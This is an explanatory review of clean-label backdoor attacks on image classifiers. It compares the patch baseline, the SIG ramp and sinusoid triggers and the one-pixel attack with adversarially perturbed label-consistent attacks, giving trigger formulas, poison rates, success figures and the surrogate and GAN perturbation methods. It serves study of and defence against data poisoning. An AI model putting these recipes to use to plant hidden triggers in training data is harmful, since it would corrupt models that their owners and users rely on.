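# Non-adversarial clean-label backdoor attacks, and how they compare with adversarially perturbed ones

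## What is a non-adversarial clean-label backdoor attack?

A backdoor attack plants a hidden rule in a machine-learning model during training. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger, the model outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance. In a clean-label backdoor attack, every training example that the attacker alters keeps its correct label. In the simplest kind, the non-adversarial attack, the attacker only adds the same fixed pattern to ordinary training images of the target class. In the better-known kind, the attacker first distorts each image so that a classifier tends to get it wrong, then adds the pattern.

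A non-adversarial clean-label backdoor attack is a clean-label attack that doesn't use adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image computed against a model to make that model err. The name is a little confusing, since every backdoor attack has an adversary behind it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) used the phrase "non-adversarial clean label attack" for this version.

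### How a backdoor gets into a classifier

An image classifier is a function $f_\theta$ that takes an image and returns one of a fixed list of classes. Its behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, the parameters $\theta$. Training starts from $n$ labelled images and looks for parameters that make the average loss small:

$$\text{average loss} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(x_1, y_1, \theta) + \dots + \mathcal{L}(x_n, y_n, \theta)}{n}$$

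The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is high when the model gives a low probability to the correct label $y_i$ of image $x_i$, and close to zero when it gives a high one. Each step of the search takes a random handful of images, computes which change in the parameters would lower their loss, and moves the parameters a little in that direction. The procedure doesn't specify which features of an image the model should use, so using any pattern that occurs together with a label can lower the loss. Images that the model currently gets wrong also change the parameters more than images it gets right, and the attack in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) relies on this effect.

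The original backdoor attack on deep networks was dirty-label, meaning the attacker changes labels as well as images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) copied randomly chosen training images, added a small trigger to each copy, gave the copies the label they wanted the trigger to produce, and added them to the training set. Each copy's label doesn't match its content. Only the trigger predicts the new label, so a model that learns to use it greatly lowers its loss.

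On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. Across all 90 pairs of source and target digit, the backdoored models failed to output the attacker's digit on at most 0.09% of triggered images, and their error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the backdoor. On US traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note caused the model to classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, and a small picture of a bomb did the same for 94.2%. The backdoor also worked on a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note stuck to it. A user who tests such a model on held-out images won't notice the backdoor, because those images do not contain the trigger.

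In that work the attacker also ran the training. Turner and colleagues repeated the attack by only poisoning the data, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs with ten classes and 5,000 training images in each. About 75 relabelled images out of 50,000 were enough.

### Wrong labels, and what changes without them

The weakness of the dirty-label attack is that its poisoned images are visibly mislabelled. Turner and colleagues showed that finding some of them takes little effort. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, ran it over a training set in which 100 of 50,000 images were poisoned, and ranked the images by loss. Roughly 20 of the 300 images with the highest loss were poisoned, compared with an average of 0.6 in a random draw of 300. The filter misses most of the poisoned images, but a person who looks through those 300 will find several that plainly don't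 match their labels, which is enough to reveal tampering.

A mismatch between a sample's content and its label exposes the sample even when the trigger is invisible, as Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) point out in *A New Backdoor Attack in CNNs by Training Set Corruption*. The same holds for text. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labelled "no hate speech". In some settings, the attacker also has no access to the labels. *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) deals with active learning, where the system selects unlabelled examples for human annotators to label, so the attacker can alter an image but cannot choose its label.

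Under the clean-label restriction, the attacker may put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class. This rules out the mislabelled images that made the dirty-label attack so easy. If a photograph of a bird is labelled "bird" and has a small pattern in the corner, the beak and wings already predict the label. The model can therefore reach a low loss on this image without the pattern, and linking the pattern to the class reduces the loss little further. Barni and colleagues expected to have to poison a larger fraction of the data to compensate, and *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on defences, states as a general rule that clean-label attacks are stealthier but succeed less often.

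### Four choices

Any of these attacks can be written as one recipe. The attacker takes a base image $x$, may add a perturbation $\eta$ to it, applies the trigger with a function $T$, and attaches a label $y'$. The poisoned example is

$$\big(T(x + \eta),\; y'\big)$$

The attacker still has to decide which base images to use, whether to perturb them, what the trigger looks like, and which label to attach. Some of the options require a surrogate model, which the attacker trains or borrows to stand in for the victim's.

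| Attack | Base images | Perturbed before the trigger? | Trigger | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label attack (Gu and colleagues) | Other classes | No | Fixed small patch | Changed to the target class |
| Patch baseline (Turner and colleagues) | Target class | No | Fixed corner pattern | Kept |
| Sinusoidal attack, SIG (Barni and colleagues) | Target class | No | Fixed faint wave across the image | Kept |
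| Label-consistent attack, LC (Turner and colleagues) | Target class | Yes, to raise a surrogate's loss | Fixed corner pattern | Kept |
| Optimised triggers (Narcissus, COMBAT) | Target class | No | Computed with a surrogate | Kept |

A non-adversarial clean-label attack uses base images from the target class, keeps their correct labels, adds no loss-raising perturbation ($\eta = 0$), and applies a fixed trigger that was not tuned against a model. The patch baseline and SIG meet this definition. The condition on the trigger excludes attacks like Narcissus and COMBAT, which add no separate loss-raising perturbation to the base images but optimise the trigger.

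A fixed trigger can still be carefully designed. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives its trigger from a formula about the statistics of natural images, with no model and no training data, and it counts as non-adversarial under this definition. The paper sorts attacks slightly differently, by whether the attacker needs to train or optimise anything and whether the attacker needs data to design the attack. It classes SIG as needing neither, and LC, Narcissus and COMBAT as needing both.

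In the table, the patch baseline and LC differ only in the perturbation, so a difference in their results, with everything else equal, measures what the perturbation contributes. SIG and LC differ in both the perturbation and the trigger, so comparing them mixes the two effects. Turner and colleagues tested a small corner patch, and their result does not settle how well other fixed triggers work, although *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) credits them with the common verdict that a fixed trigger on target-class images is ineffective.

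The naming also adds to the confusion, because many papers use "CL" for an attack by Turner and colleagues without saying which one. For instance, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* describes "CL" as adding small, low-visibility patches, which would fit the patch baseline just as well as LC.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). For a target class $t$, Turner and colleagues define it as

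$$\mathrm{ASR} = \Pr\big[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t \,\big]$$

The ASR is the share of test images from all the other classes that the model assigns to the target class once the trigger is added. The condition $y \neq t$ leaves out images that already belong to the target class. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), omits this condition and computes the ASR over the whole test set. For example, if a CIFAR-10 model has no backdoor, is right 87% of the time and spreads its errors evenly, a trigger that does nothing has an ASR of about 1.4% with the condition and 10% without it. The two numbers are close for attacks that nearly always work, but weak attacks look noticeably better without the condition.

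Some papers report accuracy on triggered inputs instead, the share of triggered images that still receive their correct label:

$$\Pr\big[\, f_\theta(T(x)) = y \,\big]$$

Low accuracy on triggered images means a successful attack, but subtracting that accuracy from 100% does not give the attack success rate (ASR). Khaddaj and colleagues report both measures for the same models. At a poison ratio of 5%, their non-adversarial attack left 71.68% accuracy on triggered images and had an ASR of 26.09%, while subtraction would have given 28.32%. At 10%, accuracy was 52.08% and the ASR was 50.62%, while subtraction would have given 47.92%.

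The accuracy and the ASR need not add up to 100%, for two reasons. First, the models get about 13% of clean images wrong, and these ordinary mistakes lower the accuracy without raising the ASR. Second, Khaddaj and colleagues add the trigger to every validation image, including those of the target class, for which the attacker's label is correct, so a perfect attack on CIFAR-10 still leaves 10% accuracy. For example, one of their dirty-label attacks has an ASR of 99.21% and leaves an accuracy of 10.67%.

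Results from two papers may not be fully comparable even when both use the same formula. Barni and colleagues average their traffic-sign results over the seven of fifteen classes where the attack worked best, which makes it look more effective. The trigger can also be stronger at test time than in the training data. When Turner and colleagues trained with a faint trigger and tested with a fully visible one, every case with an ASR above 20% rose to essentially 100%. An attacker can often use a stronger trigger at test time because nobody may be inspecting the inputs then, but the resulting ASR isn't comparable to one measured with the same trigger strength in training and testing.

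### Counting the poison

The poison rate is the share of examples that the attacker has altered, and it has two denominators in common use. Turner and colleagues divide by the size of the target class, as do Barni and colleagues. Abbasi and colleagues and *NT-ML* divide by the whole training set. On CIFAR-10 the conversion is a factor of ten. If an attacker poisons 300 images, that is

$$\frac{300}{5{,}000} = 6\% \text{ of the target class}, \qquad \frac{300}{50{,}000} = 0.6\% \text{ of the training set}$$

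Turner and colleagues also test poisoning 20, 75, 1,250 and 5,000 images, which are 0.4%, 1.5%, 25% and 100% of the class, or 0.04%, 0.15%, 2.5% and 10% of the training set. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the training set, so a clean-label attack on one class cannot poison more than that.

The gap widens with more classes. Yang and colleagues report an attack on IN-100, a set of 100 image classes, that poisons 520 images. That is 0.4% of the training data, but about 40% of the target class if the classes are equal in size.

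Khaddaj and colleagues are among the few to run both forms of the attack side by side, but they do not state whether their 5% and 10% poisoning rates are fractions of the training set or of the target class. They define the attacker's budget in general as a fraction of the training set. If that definition applies here, the 10% setting would put the trigger on every target-class image. When Turner and colleagues did this, their model misclassified the whole target class whenever the trigger was absent, whereas the clean accuracy of Khaddaj and colleagues' model stayed at about 87%. Judging from these accuracy figures, the percentages are more likely fractions of the target class, or 250 and 500 images.

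### What the attacker knows and controls

In every form of the attack, the attacker has to get altered examples into the training data and later add the trigger to the inputs they want the model to misclassify. The other assumptions differ a lot between forms.

In Gu and colleagues' *BadNets*, the attacker trains the model. The attacker can add data with any labels, change the learning rate and even set the parameters by hand, but cannot change the architecture, which the user specifies, or access the user's private validation images.

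For LC, Turner and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the architecture and training procedure and has access to data like the victim's, but does not control the training. The attacker computes the perturbations with a surrogate, a separate model trained beforehand. Turner and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, whose surrogate had a deliberately dissimilar architecture and was trained on another dataset with the same ten classes. The attack was somewhat less effective but still clearly beat the unperturbed baseline. So the surrogate does not have to resemble the victim's model closely, but the attacker still needs either images from several classes to train one or a ready-made model for the same task. Narcissus and COMBAT also need a surrogate, to compute the trigger.

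The non-adversarial attacker needs no surrogate model. Barni and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the victim's network, can access only some of the target-class images, and cannot change labels. Yang and colleagues fix the trigger before the attacker has seen any images, assuming only that the task involves natural images. Some familiarity with the data can still help in choosing a pattern. Barni and colleagues used a gradual brightness ramp for handwritten digits but switched to a wave for traffic signs, where their tests confirmed that a ramp was hard for the network to detect.

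## What were the non-adversarial attacks of 2019?

Two attacks from 2019 meet the definition of a non-adversarial clean-label attack. Barni and colleagues built theirs to show that an attacker can plant a backdoor without changing any labels, and they reported that it worked. Turner and colleagues wanted a weak baseline for their perturbed attack and reported that the one they built was ineffective. The two groups used different triggers, datasets and poison rates, which probably explains part of the difference in their results.

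### A one-pixel attack from 2018

An even simpler attack had appeared in August 2018. Alberti, Pondenkandath and colleagues (2018), in *Are You Tampering With My Data?*, picked one pixel position at random and set its blue value to zero in every training image of one class. They did not change the labels or use any optimisation. In a 32-by-32 colour image, this changes about 0.03% of the values.

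They made the same change to that class in the validation images, so accuracy looked normal throughout training. When they put the altered pixel on test images of a different class, four of their six networks misclassified between 74.1% and 98.9% of them. These figures include all wrong answers, so the ASR may be lower. DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, was less affected, but it still made about 24 times as many errors on that class as the same network trained on clean data.

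Because every training image of the class has the altered pixel, the model learns to rely on that pixel and tends to misclassify ordinary images of the class. Alberti and colleagues wanted this effect because it confirmed that the pixel was causing the behaviour, but they noted that a real attacker would not want it. Anyone who tests the model on clean images will notice that it fails on one class.

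### Sufficient but not necessary

Barni and colleagues set out to avoid that failure. Their attacker picks a target class $t$, takes a fraction $\alpha$ of its training images, and adds the same signal $v$ to each of them:

$$x^b = x + v$$

Each altered image $x^b$ replaces its original $x$ in the training set and keeps the label $t$. The attacker doesn't have to decide in advance which class to attack, because the poisoning involves only the target class.

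Barni and colleagues want the model to treat the signal as a sufficient condition for the target class but not a necessary one. Sufficient means that adding the signal to an image of another class is enough to get the answer $t$. Not necessary means that the model still recognises ordinary images of class $t$ without the signal. The fraction $\alpha$ controls the balance between the two, as two proportions in the training data show:

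$$\Pr[\text{label } t \mid \text{signal present}] = 1, \qquad \Pr[\text{signal present} \mid \text{label } t] = \alpha$$

The first proportion is 1 for any $\alpha$ above zero, because no other class contains the signal, so the signal predicts the label perfectly wherever it occurs. The second proportion determines how much the model can rely on the signal. At $\alpha = 1$, as in the one-pixel attack, the signal is enough to identify the whole class, and the model doesn't have to learn anything else about it. At $\alpha = 0.3$, 70% of the class lacks the signal, so the model has to learn other features to classify those images correctly. If $\alpha$ is too small, too few training images contain the signal for the model to learn it.

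Barni and colleagues knew of one earlier backdoor attack without relabelling, but its attacker, unlike theirs, also wanted the model to misclassify target-class images without the signal. Their citation for it appears only as a question mark, but the description fits the one-pixel attack. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a survey co-written by Barni and Tondi, supports this reading by listing the one-pixel attack as the first clean-label backdoor attack and Barni and colleagues' 2019 attack as the one that overcame its drawbacks.

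### Three signals

The paper defines three signals. In each formula, $v(i,j)$ is the amount added to the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, $m$ is the number of columns, and $\Delta$ is the strength. The ramp is

$$v(i,j) = \frac{j\,\Delta}{m}$$

The triangle is

$$v(i,j) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{j\,\Delta}{m} & \text{for } 1 \le j \le m/2 \\[2mm] \dfrac{(m-j)\,\Delta}{m} & \text{for } m/2 < j \le m \end{cases}$$

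The sinusoid, with frequency $f$, is

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right)$$

None of these depends on the row $i$, so every row of the image gets the same change. The ramp brightens the image gradually, from almost nothing at the left edge to $\Delta$ at the right. The triangle is brightest in the middle, where it reaches half of $\Delta$. (In Barni and colleagues' conference slides, the two halves of the triangle are swapped, which makes the middle darkest, so it isn't clear which version they ran.) The sinusoid adds faint vertical stripes by brightening some columns and darkening others. With $f = 6$ on an image 32 pixels wide, each wave is a little over five pixels wide.

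In the main experiments, the training strength was 30 for the digits and 20 for the traffic signs. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as is usual, these are at most 12% and 8% of the full range. The handwritten digits in MNIST sit on a nearly uniform dark background, where a network can easily detect a gradual ramp that a person would struggle to see.

Barni and colleagues claim that the signals are hard to see, but they support this with example images rather than a test with human viewers. They consider the ramp invisible even at strength 40, and the wave almost, but not perfectly, invisible at strength 20. The 2021 survey, however, describes both as "pretty strong" triggers.

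### Results on handwritten digits

MNIST has about 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images for each digit. Barni and colleagues trained a small convolutional network that is 99% accurate without an attack. In a first demonstration, they added the ramp to 30% of the training 3s. The trained model still classified clean digits almost perfectly, but it labelled most other digits as 3 when they carried the ramp.

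They then varied the target digit, the fraction poisoned and the ramp's strength at test time, keeping its strength in training at 30. The table gives the ASR over all digits other than the target.

| Target digit | Share of the class poisoned | Test strength 30 | Test strength 40 | Test strength 60 | Test strength 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 77% | 83% | 91% | 93% |
| 2 | 30% | 71% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
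| 2 | 40% | 85% | 91% | 96% | 97% |
| 4 | 20% | 23% | 27% | 34% | 44% |
| 4 | 30% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 90% |
| 4 | 40% | 69% | 77% | 88% | 92% |
| 7 | 20% | 28% | 35% | 45% | 55% |
| 7 | 30% | 49% | 61% | 77% | 87% |
| 7 | 40% | 70% | 77% | 86% | 90% |
| 9 | 20% | 67% | 75% | 86% | 89% |
| 9 | 30% | 73% | 79% | 88% | 92% |
| 9 | 40% | 91% | 95% | 99% | 99% |

Poisoning more of the class usually raises the ASR. At test strength 30, the average over the four digits rises from 49% to 65% to 79% as the poisoned fraction goes from 20% to 30% to 40%. The effect varies widely between digits. With 4 as the target, the ASR rises from 23% at the lowest fraction to 69% at the highest, and almost all of that gain comes between 20% and 30%. With 2 as the target, the ASR starts at 77%, drops to 71%, then rises to 85%. The drop is probably variation between training runs, but the table doesn't include the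 spread, so it's hard to tell how much of the rest is noise too.

A stronger ramp at test time helps in every row. At the 40% fraction, raising the strength from 30 to 80 increases the average from 79% to almost 95%.

The table doesn't include a clean model tested on the same ramps, and a strong ramp alone might push some digits towards the wrong class. But that can't explain most of the attack's success. At test strength 80 with 4 as the target, doubling the poisoned fraction raises the ASR from 44% to 92% on the same test images, so the extra 48 points must come from training.

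Accuracy on clean digits stayed above 97% in all of these settings. Barni and colleagues report that the attack weakens rapidly when the fraction falls below 20%, but they give no figures.

Barni and colleagues also planted two backdoors in one model, with the ramp on 40% of the 5s and the triangle on 40% of the 9s. Both worked, but the model confused the two targets somewhat when the ramp was on the image. They suggest this may be because the signals are similar. The triangle is identical to the ramp on one half of the image, whichever version of the triangle's formula they used.

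### Results on traffic signs

The second experiment is closer to realistic use. Barni and colleagues used the 16 largest classes of GTSRB, a German collection of traffic-sign photographs, with about 1,000 training images per class. They trained LeNet-5, a small and fairly old network, which reached about 98% accuracy on clean data. The attacker added the wave, with frequency 6 and strength 20, to 20% of the target class, or about 200 images.

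| Target sign | Test strength 20 | Test strength 30 | Test strength 40 | Test strength 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit 50 | 73% | 81% | 79% | 83% |
| Another speed limit | 39% | 62% | 76% | 87% |
| A prohibition sign | 52% | 71% | 83% | 93% |
| A danger sign | 26% | 48% | 60% | 78% |

These are the flattering averages over the best seven of fifteen classes. Barni and colleagues do not report the average over all fifteen, but simple arithmetic gives its limits. It can't be higher than the figure in the table. If the attack failed completely on the other eight classes, the 73% in the first row would become

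$$\frac{7}{15} \times 73\% \approx 34\%$$

With each class weighted equally, the attack success rate (ASR) at the training strength is between 34% and 73% for the speed limit 50 sign. For the danger sign it is between 12% and 26%, which is a weak attack.

The attack generally worked best on other speed limit signs, as one would expect, because they look like the target speed limit 50 sign. In many cases it also needed a fairly strong wave at test time, up to three times the training strength. Unlike with the digits, poisoning a larger fraction of the class didn't help much. A stronger wave during training would help, but would also be easier to see. Accuracy on clean signs was above 95% for every class.

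The attack could also plant two backdoors at once here. At test strength 40, the ASR was 80% for the speed limit 50 sign, with a wave of frequency 6, and 56% for the prohibition sign, with a wave of frequency 3, again averaged over the best seven classes. The prohibition sign had reached 83% as the only target, but with a wave of a different frequency, so adding another backdoor didn't necessarily cause the drop.

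Barni and colleagues claimed only that their attack on traffic signs was effective "to some extent". They left the search for a better signal to future work and suggested that local patterns might suit this task better than a wave across the whole image.

### Is the cost really ten times as many images?

Barni and colleagues conclude that an attacker who doesn't change the labels has to poison a percentage of samples an order of magnitude larger than one who does. They compare their 20% to 40% with the 1% to 4% in a 2018 attack with relabelling by Liao and colleagues. Their own percentages are fractions of one class, but they don't state what the 1% to 4% is a fraction of. If it is a fraction of the whole training set, the comparison doesn't support their conclusion, because 20% to 40% of one MNIST digit is 2% to 4% of all the training images.

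The conclusion may still be right. On CIFAR-10, about 75 relabelled images were enough, or 0.15% of the training set. The smallest fraction in the digit table is about 1,200 images out of 60,000, or 2%, roughly thirteen times as much. For the traffic signs it's 200 out of 16,000, or 1.25%, roughly eight times as much. This is only a rough check, because the datasets, networks and triggers all differ, but it gives about the same factor of ten.

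### The patch baseline

Turner and colleagues instead developed their version from the dirty-label attack of Gu and colleagues by removing the attacker's freedom to choose labels. The fullest description of this version is in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier draft of their paper by Turner, Tsipras and Mądry.

The attacker overwrites the bottom-right 3-by-3 pixels of each chosen target-class image with a fixed black-and-white pattern and changes nothing else. At test time, the attacker puts the same pattern on images from the other nine CIFAR-10 classes.

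Turner and colleagues tested all ten classes as targets at each of five poison rates, from 0.4% to 100% of the target class. They always attacked a residual network (ResNet), a standard type of image classifier, trained for 100,000 steps in batches of 50 images, and didn't adjust the network or training procedure for any of the attacks. In the basic comparison, they trained without data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, because augmentation can hide a pattern in the corner. Barni and colleagues did train with augmentation.

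The patch covers 9 of 1,024 pixels, less than 1% of the image, but it replaces those pixels completely, so anyone who looks at the image can see it. The ramp and the wave instead make small changes to pixels across the whole image.

Turner and colleagues used Gu and colleagues' pattern for consistency, and called the effect of other patterns an important question for further work. Later in the paper, they tested a fainter version and one repeated in all four corners, but they combined these with their perturbations. They didn't try to find the best fixed trigger for unperturbed images.

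Turner and colleagues found the baseline ineffective with fewer than 300 images, or 6% of the class. This is consistent with the results of Barni and colleagues, whose attack weakened quickly below 20% of the class. Turner and colleagues tested five poison rates, and only one, 25%, falls in the range where Barni and colleagues reported success.

### Which came first?

Barni and colleagues finished their paper first, in February 2019, and presented it at an image-processing conference in Taipei later that year. The final paper by Turner and colleagues, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, is from December 2019.

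The earlier draft complicates this, because it already contains both the patch baseline and the perturbed attack. The draft is undated, but its newest references are from 2018, and at least one later paper dates it to that year. It was circulating by May 2019 at the latest, when *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) cited the work of Turner and colleagues among recently proposed backdoor attacks. So the patch baseline probably predates Barni and colleagues' attack, although Barni and colleagues were the first of the two groups to present a fixed trigger on ordinary images as an attack worth using.

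The two groups seem to have worked independently. Barni and colleagues do not cite the draft, and Turner and colleagues cite neither them nor the one-pixel attack, even in the December version. In that version, they write that attacks restricted to correctly labelled samples existed only for targeted poisoning, where the attacker wants to change the model's answer on particular test examples. This was already out of date, because the one-pixel attack had appeared sixteen months earlier and the paper by Barni and colleagues ten months earlier.

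### Names and credit

The attack by Barni and colleagues is now usually called SIG, after the sinusoidal signal, although that is only one of its three signals. *UltraClean* (2023), a paper on defences, correctly lists SIG as a clean-label attack and gives the formula for the sinusoid, but omits the ramp, which produced the strong results on digits.

*Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (Dao, Doan and Wong, AAAI 2026) wrongly lists the attack as dirty-label, alongside BadNets. The title of the paper that introduced the attack, as given in Dao and colleagues' reference list, ends with "Without Label Poisoning". They credit Turner and colleagues with pioneering clean-label backdoor attacks, so their account of them starts with the perturbed attack and leaves out the simpler one.

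The patch baseline had no settled name for several years. Turner and colleagues called it the "clean-label baseline", the "clean-label Gu et al. (2017) attack" and, in an appendix, the "naive baseline". In 2023 Khaddaj and colleagues, a group that also included Mądry, called it non-adversarial, or "Clean-Label (no adv.)" for short. They credited it to Turner and colleagues, who had introduced it under the heading "An (ineffective) baseline".

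## Why does perturbing the images help the model learn the trigger?

A model gains little from learning the trigger on an ordinary target-class image, because the content already predicts the label. In their earlier draft, Turner and colleagues add that a small fraction of the training images contain the trigger, so they expect the model to link it only weakly to the target class. Perturbing an image makes its label hard to predict from its content, so the trigger becomes the easiest way to predict the label.

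Kirci and Gursoy give the same explanation for why clean-label attacks on text are difficult. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* lists suppressing an image's distinguishing features as one of three ways to create a clean-label backdoor. The other two are a strong, purpose-built trigger and feature collision, which makes an image resemble a different one in the network's internal features.

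### A worked example

A small example with made-up numbers shows how large the effect can be. Take a model that only decides whether an image belongs to the target class, using the score

$$z = c + w\,s$$

Here $c$ is the score from the image's content, $w$ is the weight the model gives to the trigger, and $s$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The model gives the target class a probability of $1/(1+e^{-z})$, so it predicts that class when $z$ is positive. Suppose the model has already learned the content, so that $c$ stays fixed and only $w$ can change.

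For a target-class training image, $z$ is also the margin, meaning the score in favour of the correct label. The loss on such an image is $\log(1+e^{-z})$. If the image has the trigger, one training step raises $w$ in proportion to

$$\text{pull} = \frac{1}{1+e^{z}}$$

With $w = 0$, a plain image with a content score of 4 has a 98% probability of being classified correctly, and its pull on the trigger weight is $1/(1+e^{4})$, or about 0.018. A perturbed image with a content score of $-2$ has a 12% probability of being classified correctly, and its pull is $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.88, which is 49 times as large.

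The model needs a trigger weight of $w = 6$ to reach a margin of 4 on the perturbed image, but it already has that margin on the plain image without any trigger weight.

At test time, the attacker adds the trigger to an image from another class. If the image's content score is $-4$, the model correctly gives the target class a very low probability without the trigger. A trigger weight of 6 raises the score to $+2$ and the probability to 88%.

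| | Plain image | Perturbed image |
|---|---|---|
| Content score | 4 | −2 |
| Pull on the trigger weight at the start | 0.018 | 0.88 |
| Trigger weight needed for a margin of 4 | 0 | 6 |
| Score of a triggered test image at that weight | −4 | +2 |

The plain image still has a small pull, so with enough training the trigger weight would keep growing. But the pull shrinks as the weight grows. If the training steps are very small, the amount of training needed to raise the trigger weight from 0 to $w$ is proportional to

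$$w + e^{c}\,(e^{w} - 1)$$

The test image reaches a score of zero, where the model is undecided, at $w = 4$. Reaching $w = 4$ takes about 2,930 units of training with the plain image and about 11 with the perturbed one. This is a factor of 260, compared with the initial factor of 49.

### Before the model has learned the content

The example assumes that the model has already learned the content, but at the start of training all the weights are near zero. Every image therefore has a score near zero, and the plain and perturbed images both have a pull of about one half. During this period, the model can learn an easy trigger even from plain images. In this simple model, later training doesn't lower the trigger weight, because no image from another class contains the trigger.

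How large the trigger weight grows depends on how fast the model learns the content. The total pull on a weight is summed over all the images that contain the feature, and it's larger for a stronger feature. If the trigger is on 6% of the target class, a content feature of the same strength that appears in every image of the class has about 17 times the total pull. The content score then rises quickly, and by the time it reaches 4, the pull on the trigger weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.018. An attacker with plain images can respond by poisoning more of the class or using a stronger trigger. Yang and colleagues similarly say that a fixed trigger has to change the network's features distinctively and consistently enough to be learnable even though ordinary class content dominates.

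Machine-learning theorists call the general effect gradient starvation. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) use the term in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* for cases where the most frequent features in a dataset prevent a network from learning rarer features that are just as informative. Their equations for a network with one hidden layer contain the same factor, $1/(1+e^{\text{margin}})$, as the example above. They also find that a network learns more frequent classes and larger inputs faster. Their closed-form results need strong assumptions, such as each class consisting of a single image repeated many times.

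A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), demonstrates the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points in a plane. The classes differ both horizontally and vertically. When a straight line can't separate them, the network learns a curved boundary that uses both directions. When the points are shifted slightly so that a straight line can separate the classes with a small gap on either side, the network uses only the horizontal direction. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, a different optimiser and a different architecture did not change this.

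The paper also proves a version of the effect for two features. At the end of training, the network's response to the weaker feature falls as the stronger feature gets stronger. If the content is the stronger feature and the trigger the weaker one, then weakening the content, as the perturbation is meant to do, should increase the response to the trigger. But neither paper is about backdoors, and the theorem fits this case only loosely. It treats the network as linear in its parameters and assumes that the two features overlap only slightly across the training examples, while every poisoned image contains both content and trigger.

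### Two ways to make an image hard

LC comes in two versions, which differ in how the attacker makes the base images hard to classify.

The first version maximises the loss of a surrogate model. Given a target-class image $x$ with label $y$ and a surrogate with parameters $\theta$, the attacker looks for

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \underset{\|x' - x\|_p \,\le\, \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \mathcal{L}(x', y, \theta)$$

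This is the image with the highest loss among all images within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Turner and colleagues measure the distance in two ways. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The $\ell_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it allows large changes in a few places if the rest of the image changes little.

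They search with projected gradient descent. Each step changes the pixels in the direction that raises the surrogate's loss, and the method moves any result outside the allowed distance back to the boundary. They take 100 steps of size $1.5\varepsilon/100$, so the steps can add up to one and a half times the allowed distance.

For most experiments, Turner and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 300$ in the $\ell_2$ norm, with pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this allows a typical change of

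$$\frac{300}{\sqrt{3{,}072}} \approx 5.4$$

per value, or about 2% of the range. They also tried 600 and 1,200. Larger perturbations made the attack more successful, but at 600 a few images looked mislabelled, and at 1,200 the distortion was obvious.

Attackers normally use adversarial perturbations to fool a trained model at test time. Here, the perturbations have to make the images hard to classify for a model that hasn't been trained yet. This can work because perturbations computed for one model often fool others too. The attacker computes them once, and they don't change during the victim's training.

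The surrogate is itself adversarially trained, meaning its training included images perturbed to fool it. Large perturbations computed on such a model tend to make an image look like another class, while those computed on a standard model tend to look like noise. In the draft, Turner and colleagues compare attacks using the two kinds of surrogate. The attacks worked about equally well at $\varepsilon = 300$, the strength they settled on, but differed greatly at larger values such as 600.

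The second version uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model that learns to produce realistic images. Its generator $G$ turns a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Small changes to the latent vector usually make small, natural-looking changes to the image, so moving in small steps from one vector to another gradually turns the first image into the second.

The attacker takes a target-class image $x_1$ and an image $x_2$ from a different class, and finds a latent vector for each that reproduces it as closely as possible:

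$$z_i = \underset{z}{\arg\min}\; \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

The poisoned image, before the trigger, comes from a point between the two vectors:

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\big)$$

At $\tau = 0$ the formula gives the generator's copy of the original image, and at $\tau = 1$ its copy of the image from the other class. (Both versions of the paper print the formula with $\tau$ and $1-\tau$ swapped, but their example images and the small values they choose for $\tau$ only make sense in the order used here.) The copies are imperfect, so the method changes the image somewhat even at $\tau = 0$.

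Turner and colleagues tested values of $\tau$ up to 0.3, with deer as the target class. Below 0.2, the attack did about as well as the patch baseline. From 0.2 upwards, it did substantially better when they poisoned 6% of the class. They chose 0.2 because the images usually still looked like their labels up to that value.

This version needs more preparation. Turner and colleagues trained a separate GAN for each pair of classes and ran 1,000 steps of gradient descent to find the latent vectors. A single GAN for all classes gave similar results.

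### Why maximising the loss works better

Both methods beat the patch baseline, but loss maximisation beats interpolation, especially when the attacker allows large changes. The difference between them surprised Turner and colleagues at first, because both produce images that are hard to classify without the trigger.

Their explanation is that the trigger needs enough weight to override strong evidence for another class, because at test time it appears on a clear image of that class and the model must still output the target class. An interpolated image is blurry and contains little evidence for any class, so a model can classify it correctly with only a weak link between the trigger and the target class. An adversarially perturbed image contains features of a wrong class, so the model can classify it correctly only if the trigger outweighs them, which is much closer to what happens at test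 time.

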